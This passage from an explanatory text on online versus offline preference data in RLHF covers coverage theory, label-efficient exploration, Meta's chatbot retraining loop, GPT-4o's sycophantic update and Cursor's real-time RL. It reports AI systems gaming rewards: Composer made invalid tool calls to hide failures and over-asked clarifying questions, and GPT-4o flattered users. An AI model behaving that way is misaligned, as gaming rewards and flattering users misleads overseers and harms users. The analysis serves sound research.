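The later labels contain 100 times as many good responses as the early ones. Since the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the reward model can estimate the value of good responses about ten times as precisely. The last row matters more as training continues, because once most responses are good, the reward model has to learn which good response is best, and the early pairs contain almost no direct evidence of that.

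The same reasoning explains why it helps to improve a policy in stages. Xiong and colleagues consider rejection sampling, a way of imitating the best policy under a KL penalty by drawing responses from the starting policy and discarding most of them. The program keeps each response with probability

$$e^{-(R-r)/\eta},$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, $R$ is the highest possible reward and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a gap of 1 between typical and best responses and a weight of 0.1, it keeps about one response in 22,000. If the program instead lowers the penalty weight over 11 stages, and trains the policy on each stage's results before starting the next, it can keep about 40% at every stage. These stages use a fixed reward model and no new labels. When labels also arrive in stages, each batch benefits from the improved policy in the same way.

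### Coverage in theory

Theorists use "coverage" to mean how well the data represent the behaviour an agent needs to learn about. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name limited coverage as a fundamental problem of offline learning, along with the mismatch between the data and the policy to be learned.

For comparisons, coverage depends on how the two responses in each pair differ. Xiong and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and tone. They bound how far an offline policy can fall short of the best one by a multiple of

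$$\sqrt{v^\top V^{-1} v},$$

where $v$ is the average difference in features between the best policy's responses and those of a reference policy. The matrix $V$ records which differences the stored pairs cover, as in the exploration bonus based on past comparisons. If good responses stand out by their tone and the stored pairs differ only in length, adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't improve this guarantee at all.

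This bound treats coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes as the policy improves. Its coverage number, $C$, compares the variation in the best policy's responses to the variation in the sampling policy's responses, in the direction the sampling policy covers worst. A smaller $C$ means better coverage. $C$ can't exceed the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the sampling policy's. If the best policy gives a response half the time, the ratio for that response is 500 when the sampling policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts, and 5 when the sampling policy gives it once in ten.

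Kim and colleagues analyse DPO, the method without a separate reward model. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers of labels needed are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Here $C$ describes the worst coverage that the starting policy might have, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance between the learned parameters and the best ones, and $R$ limits how far apart the starting and best parameters can be. (This $R$ is not a reward.) With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, the formulas give these values:

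| Permitted error $\varepsilon$ | Offline | On-policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 23,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 39,000 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 | 400 |

The values are only illustrative. Both methods need a first batch of about $C$ labels, because only the starting policy is available to write responses. After that, offline collection keeps sampling with the same poor coverage, while each on-policy batch comes from a better policy. The advantage of on-policy collection is therefore small for a rough result and grows as the target becomes more precise, until it levels off at about $C/R^2$, which is 400 in this example.

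On-policy collection doesn't need an exploration bonus to get this advantage, but the starting policy must produce enough good responses for the first batch to be useful. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that online methods can learn only from what the policy produces. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that on-policy learning matters most when the best policy is far from the reference policy.

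Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid depending on the starting policy's coverage. Half of the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture chosen in advance to cover every feature well. In theory, two rounds of labelling are then enough, and $C$ drops out of the formula. However, computing this mixture requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be hard for a real language model.

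The analysis assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If their preferences are flawed, the policy converges to them, and it does so with fewer labels when comparisons are collected on-policy.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated labeller

Asghari and colleagues report a larger reduction in the number of labels than earlier work on exploration, which they say reduced it by a factor of two to five. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been trained on example responses but not with RLHF. They used 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

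The simulated labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. Progress was measured by a win rate on 1,000 other prompts. The trained policy and the starting policy each generated one response per prompt, and the win rate was the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained policy's response.

They compared four ways of collecting labels:

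| Variant | Who writes the responses | Which pair the labeller sees | When the networks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | After all labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous period | Two random responses | Every 400 batches, from the starting point |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The most informative pair out of 16 responses | After every batch |

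In the online variant, the program first updates the reward model on the 64 new labels and then trains the policy on the pairs the labeller saw. It also trains the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards out of each set of 16. Finally, it samples 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and trains the policy on the best two and worst two, without asking for labels.

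Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline collection but much worse than their online method.

### Preventing the collapse

Earlier online methods improve for a while, but then their win rate falls sharply. A developer can return to a policy saved before the drop, or delay the drop by lowering the learning rate. Asghari and colleagues tried both, but got better results with their own solution, which changes one term in the policy update.

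The update compares two responses to the same prompt. Training pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to

$$\hat P(\text{this response wins}) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $\hat P$ comes from the reward model and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. Without the nudge, a response with an 80% chance of winning gets a push of +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. A nudge of 0.01 would change these to +0.31 and −0.29. The policy still learns to prefer the winner, but it gets slightly more encouragement than discouragement overall.

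Such a small change may matter because of how the program samples responses. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the five most probable under the policy. If it sampled from all tokens, adding a constant to every push would have no effect on average. With only five, the constant moves a little probability towards them and away from tokens that the program never samples. This could stop probability from gradually shifting to text that no labeller has compared.

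The update also includes a KL penalty, but its reference policy is a running average of recent policies instead of the starting policy. The penalty therefore slows the policy's changes without keeping it close to the starting policy. This makes fresh labels more important, because they have to correct the reward model on whatever new behavior the policy produces.

### Choosing pairs with 100 reward estimates

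The information-directed variant requires an estimate of which comparisons would teach the reward model most. Asghari and colleagues get this estimate by adding 100 small heads to the reward model. A head is a network that turns the large model's internal representation of a response into a score. The heads share that representation, so together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

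Each head adds two parts to the reward model's main estimate. One part has random parameters that never change, so the heads start with different scores for every response. The other part trains on the labels and learns to cancel these random differences wherever there is data. Suppose one head's fixed part adds 0.5 to a response's score and another's subtracts 0.5. After many comparisons of similar responses, the trained parts should remove most of that gap. For an unfamiliar response, the gap remains, which shows that the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

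For each prompt, the program considers all 120 possible pairs of 16 responses and picks the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would mostly show which wording the labeller likes, while a label on the second shows which answer is right.

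Christiano and colleagues used this same selection rule with three reward models in 2017, and it worsened performance on some tasks. A hundred heads should give a much better estimate of uncertainty than three models. The candidates also come from the current policy, which avoids asking about behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had already found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) that this kind of uncertainty estimate greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but they kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model.

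### What the saving consists of

Information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline collection with fewer than 20,000 labels, where offline collection used 200,000. Periodic and online collection also clearly beat offline collection, but not by as much.

The saving comes from generating more responses per label as well as from better labels. The online variants generate about 32 responses for every label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. Offline collection generates about four, two for the labeller and two for training the policy. When the two methods reach the same performance, information-directed exploration has generated about 640,000 responses and offline collection about 800,000. By this rough count, information-directed exploration used a tenth of the labels without generating more responses overall.

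The online and offline methods differ in more than how they collect comparisons. The offline policy trained on random pairs, while the online policy trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, and some of the tenfold saving may come from this more intensive training. The online and information-directed variants are easier to compare because their training is nearly the same and they differ mainly in which pair the labeller sees.

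### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match a billion offline labels with only a million, a saving of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They then extended both curves far beyond the data. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in their experiments.

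The projected reduction in labels is very sensitive to $b$, which controls how fast the win rate approaches 100%. According to the projection, going from 20,000 to a million labels with their method improves the win rate as much as going from 200,000 to a billion with offline collection. A 50-fold increase has the same effect as a 5,000-fold one, which implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for their method. If $b$ for offline collection were 20% higher than this implies, and the methods still matched at 20,000 and 200,000 labels, the projected reduction would be about 240-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

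The projection also depends on the assumption that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, which makes the saving grow forever. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the advantage of on-policy labels eventually levels off. Their theory covers a simpler method and uses a different measure of error, so it doesn't refute the projection. But it shows that an advantage that grows over one range of label counts may not keep growing.

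Another problem with the tenfold result is that the simulated labeller both supplied the labels and scored the finished policies. A policy that exploited only the smaller reward model would have had a lower win rate, because the simulated labeller would have rated its responses poorly. But exploiting the simulated labeller's own mistakes would have raised the win rate.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the people who labelled its training data, because training rewards the policy for exploiting their quirks. Their summarisation policy, which mostly copied sentences, looked excellent by that measure. A method that learns a labeller's preferences from a tenth of the labels may learn the labeller's blind spots from equally few.

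Asking people to judge the finished policies, or using an unrelated simulated labeller, would help separate the two. For now, the tenfold saving is good evidence about learning this simulator's preferences, while the thousandfold saving is a forecast based on the same simulator. Real labellers would also have to keep up with a system that updates after every 64 answers, which is easy for a simulator.

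### When online collection adds little

Online collection made no clear difference in Ziegler and colleagues' two style tasks, which rewarded positive or descriptive writing. The researchers tested each pair of policies on 1,024 passages.

| Comparison | Positive style | Descriptive style |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 online labels beat 5,000 offline | 50% | 52% |
| 20,000 offline labels beat 5,000 offline | 52% | 53% |

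Quadrupling the number of offline labels made almost no difference either. So 5,000 labels were apparently enough for these tasks, and choosing better samples to label could have improved little. The researchers suggest that style tasks need few labels because language models already learn a lot about sentiment from ordinary text. A reward model that starts with this knowledge may stay accurate even when the policy changes.

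For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with online collection about 65% of the time, but these comparisons are noisy. For Reddit, people preferred the policy trained on 30,000 online labels to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so differences of this size can probably arise by chance between training runs. On an automatic measure of word overlap with human summaries, online collection scored three points higher for news and almost the same for Reddit.

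Even the label counts are inexact. The researchers gave 5% of the queries to five labellers each so that they could measure agreement. Every 100 queries therefore produced 120 answers, so 60,000 labels would cover only about 50,000 different queries. The count also leaves out answers used to find reliable labellers, which can outnumber the training labels in a short run.

### Online and offline preferences in newer models

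More recent studies mostly use DPO and a simulated labeller. Their offline pairs often contain responses from other language models rather than from the starting policy. This can reverse the usual advantage of on-policy data.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of pairs on several small models. The offline pairs came from a public collection of responses by many models, and the same simulated labeller judged both kinds. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates against reference responses on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

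| Model before training | Starting score | Gain from offline pairs | Gain from on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr after one round of offline pairs | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses, while Zephyr at first gained less than half as much. After a round of offline training, Zephyr also did much better with its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples of good behaviour and later benefits more from high-quality responses.

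An explanation based on coverage is similar. Zephyr rarely wrote good responses at first, so comparing its responses provided little useful information. The public collection covered good responses better because its responses came from other models. After Zephyr had learned from that collection, comparisons between its own responses became more useful than the collection.

Sun and colleagues propose a simple test for choosing between on-policy and offline pairs. A simulated labeller compares the policy's responses with the offline ones, and the developer uses on-policy pairs if the policy's responses win more than half the time. The test identified the better data in most of their experiments. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when it favoured on-policy pairs even though offline pairs gave a gain of 8.5 points and on-policy pairs gave 5.5. All these models are small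 and old, and a stronger starting model would probably behave more like Llama 3.

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at how many pairs online collection can save. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on offline pairs, then added on-policy pairs in some versions. They measured chat ability by win rate against GPT-3.5's answers to difficult user requests, and tested knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with a second set of tests.

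| Training data | Chat score | Knowledge and reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 offline and 1,000 on-policy | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 offline and 5,000 on-policy | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline and 10,000 on-policy | 14.6 | 55.32 |

On the chat test, a mix of 20,000 offline and on-policy pairs did nearly as well as 100,000 offline pairs. Each on-policy pair consisted of the best and worst of five sampled responses, so the mix required generating more responses per pair. On the other tests, the extra offline pairs helped slightly and the on-policy pairs didn't help. The offline pairs included responses from other models and judgements by people and GPT-4, so they could supply knowledge that the small model's own responses lacked.

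## The loop in deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments described so far drew their prompts from a fixed collection, so the agent could not affect the prompts. A released chatbot affects the prompts it receives, because people reply to what it has just written, and those who dislike a new version write less or leave. If the developer trains the next version on these conversations, each release changes both the prompts and the responses in the training data.

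Releasing a chatbot also slows the loop. Every version has to pass tests before the public gets it, so a round usually takes weeks. Paid labellers still compare responses, but feedback now also comes from users, who click a thumbs-up, send another message or leave.

### Weekly rounds with paid labellers

Anthropic and Meta first ran regular rounds of comparison and retraining with paid labellers only. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new networks on all the data. Because training makes a policy's responses less varied, Anthropic gave the crowdworkers several versions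 of the policy at once.

To check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more data, they also trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came almost entirely from early models. The other had equal parts from early models, from models that used a reward model to pick their best response, and from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set, which supports what Wolf and colleagues later found in simulation. The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models and 67% of pairs from the weekly ones.

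Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process, with weekly batches of labels, more than a million comparisons in total and five successive versions of the chatbot. Meta used none of its users' data. Before each new round, labellers compared responses from the latest version to keep the reward model accurate for it. Meta trained the third version only on responses sampled from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by also training later versions on the best responses from all earlier rounds.

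### One cycle at Meta

Meta did use its users' conversations for a later product, in which people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind it. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. The other eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025, and the gaps between them ranged from 19 to 41 days. A cycle has six steps:

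1. Log users' conversations with the current version. Filters remove unsafe or identifying material, and a program thins out near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, and no character can supply more than 3%.
2. Have paid labellers compare responses by how engaging they are. For static labels, they read an existing conversation and judge its final response. For interactive labels, they chat with a character themselves and judge each turn.
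3. Train new reward models on all the comparisons so far.
4. Sample several responses to recent user prompts and keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. Train Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate these responses, along with other examples.
5. Use a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, then train with reinforcement learning against the reward model.
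6. Test the candidates offline, then run an A/B test, in which typically a random 10% of users get the new version for a week and another 10% keep the current one.

Every version starts again from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous version's parameters. This resembles the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. But each new version still learns from conversations with the previous one.

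Nie and colleagues train two reward models on the labellers' comparisons. The pointwise model gives each response its own score, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins. They use it only in evaluation, to check whether the policy has exploited the pointwise model. To stop both models from learning shortcuts, a filter limits how much the two responses in a pair can differ in length or number of emojis.

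A separate set of models is trained on users' reactions to predict whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a "love" reaction or write a comment. These predictions were poor rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favours long answers over questions. They also tend to click it at the end of a conversation, around phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night", which teaches the model to reward flattery. Some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict the reaction from the topic rather than the response.

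Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to help rank responses in step 4. This limits the damage because the policy imitates a batch of chosen responses instead of training continuously against the predictions.

### How quickly the reward model goes out of date

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models from late 2024 on four batches of static labels. Each reward model had trained on every batch up to its own date. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model agreed with the labellers, where guessing would give 50%.

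| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy on static labels fell from 72.5% on its own batch to between 56% and 58% on the next three. Its accuracy on interactive labels fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, which is about chance. Retraining restored accuracy each time. On the December batch, the December model scored 74.2% on static labels and 66.9% on interactive ones, compared with 61.9% and 54.6% for the November model. Pooling the batches did not reduce accuracy on the older ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the labellers' instructions almost unchanged.

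The September model did no worse on December's labels than on October's, though a steady drift in what users write should have produced a steady decline. Each release may change the conversations a lot at once. A reward model's score on its own batch may also be inflated. If the test pairs overlap with its training data, or come from the same conversations, part of the drop on later batches would be due to memorisation rather than distribution shift.

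Either way, the lower figures are more relevant to training, because the policy soon produces responses unlike those that labellers have compared.

Disagreement between labellers also keeps these figures down. In a separate experiment, three people labelled each pair, and a pointwise model was trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when the test also used one random label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three labellers agreed. Single labels were therefore good enough for training, but most of the improvement didn't show up when the model was tested on them. Labeller disagreement may also explain some of the weak results on interactive labels.

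Training on recent prompts also increased user engagement in an A/B test. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the chatbot's latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Compared with the second policy, the first increased engagement depth, roughly how much active users write, by 10.6% and engagement breadth, roughly how often people use the product, by 1.6%. The test isolates the effect of the prompts' age, but it doesn't test the effect of the labels' age.

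Prompts can also pass a habit from one version of a chatbot to the next, even when the reward model is neutral towards it. Each prompt is part of a real conversation, including turns written by an earlier version, and training optimises only the next response. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emoji use by removing all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy imitated the earlier turns. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as monitoring the reward.

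### Version 12

The reward models had overstated progress from the start. Before the launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the pointwise model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. After the launch, Meta could measure success with A/B tests, which didn't depend on labellers. The win rates below are the share of prompts on which the pointwise model scored the new version's response higher. User prompts come from conversations with the public, and internal prompts come from conversations with labellers and other testers.

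| Version | Release | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | September | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
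| 14 | February | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest predicted reward on user prompts but the worst result with actual users, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. The pairwise model was little help as a check. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user prompts, probably because it had learned from the same comparisons. On internal prompts the win rate fell to 43.7%, which was a warning sign. The fall in depth is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%.

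Afterwards, Nie and colleagues set an upper limit of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts in their results. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 did very well at 66.5%, so the evidence for setting the limit at 65% is weak. The gap between the two kinds of prompt distinguishes the failed version, 12, more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. Any threshold is still partly a guess, because only one version failed.

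The loop also accounts for less of the gains than the table suggests. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as the gain for the whole version. Version 10's gain came mainly from a feature that lets the model add images without a request. In another test, replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%. Retraining on fresh feedback probably helped, as the test of recent prompts suggests, but the version-by-version results can't show how much.

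### What engagement measures

Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. A user who chats on three of the seven days counts as 3/7. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can therefore rise because people leave. Suppose five users send 2 messages each and another five send 20, for an average of 11. If the first five leave, the average rises 82%, to 20. Breadth would fall in this case, so the two figures need to be read together. Only six of the eight public versions improved on both, and for two of those six, one of the gains was small enough to be due to chance.

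These measures help catch an exploited reward model. They record what users did instead of what a network predicted, so a policy can't raise them just by finding a response that the reward model overrates. Random assignment also rules out most other explanations for a difference between groups.

Engagement seems to be a good check on the reward model but a poor measure of what is good for the user, so it may not be the right true reward. Nie and colleagues state it as their goal, so by their own standard most versions succeeded. But people may send more messages because they enjoy a conversation, because they are lonely, or because the chatbot keeps them talking, and the message count doesn't distinguish these reasons. A week is also too short to reveal whether people later regret the time they spent, and months of conversation with a character could change what they want, as in the examples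 of Carroll and colleagues.

Other qualities can improve or worsen while engagement rises. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, partly because labellers marked violations and rewrote bad responses. But version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from.

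### When users like the wrong thing

An A/B test can catch responses that the reward model scores highly but users dislike, but it is much less likely to catch responses that users like and shouldn't get. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

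According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

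A small change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.12, so training will make flattery more common. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs reward.

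OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but the offline tests didn't measure sycophancy. In the A/B test, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to these impressions and released the new version.

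The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same clicks that the update used as a reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this problem with paid labellers. Meta was luckier with version 12 because users' reactions didn't match the reward model's scores.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

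OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some versions early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but takes longer to measure, so a developer must either retrain less often or train on incomplete feedback.

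### Retraining within hours

Some coding assistants have gone the other way and retrain several times a day. Cursor, a code editor, first did this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

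$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the policy should make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. There are no comparisons in this loop, and the reward comes straight from what the user did. The learning algorithm is on-policy, so every step needs data from the latest version. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Programmers benefited mainly from seeing fewer bad suggestions.

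In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. At Meta, by contrast, a further message generally counts as a success.

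Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The training program originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

The second was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. For example, if a good edit earned 1, a bad one earned −1 and a question earned 0, asking would earn more on average than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed this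 through monitoring and changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing makes sense in Tab, where nobody asked for a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for an edit, and the original reward didn't penalise failing to make one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploitation more likely but also harder to hide, since people who want working code will notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for broken code but less convincing for the clarifying questions, which look reasonable one at a time and became visible only in the overall statistics. Relying on users to notice problems also wouldn't have protected ChatGPT's users, many of whom liked the sycophantic version. Fast retraining shortens how long an exploit can last once somebody has noticed it, but until then it gives the policy more updates in which to learn the exploit.

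Another option is to review users' conversations before training on them. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a customer-service agent at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. A more capable outside model checks the agent's conversations for failures around the clock and attributes each one to the agent or to another part of the system. When the agent was at fault, training targets its first wrong decision, using a corrected version as guidance. A person must approve every release.

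Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. When Jiang and colleagues instead tried preference optimisation on a small set of corrections, the agent learned to pass customers to a human immediately and handled 15.1% of simulated cases correctly, compared with 94.1% for their own method. Outside models judged failures both for training and for the reported failure rate, so users' ratings are more independent evidence. User satisfaction with the agent started 4.6 percentage points below satisfaction with GPT-5.4 and ended 1.7 points above it.
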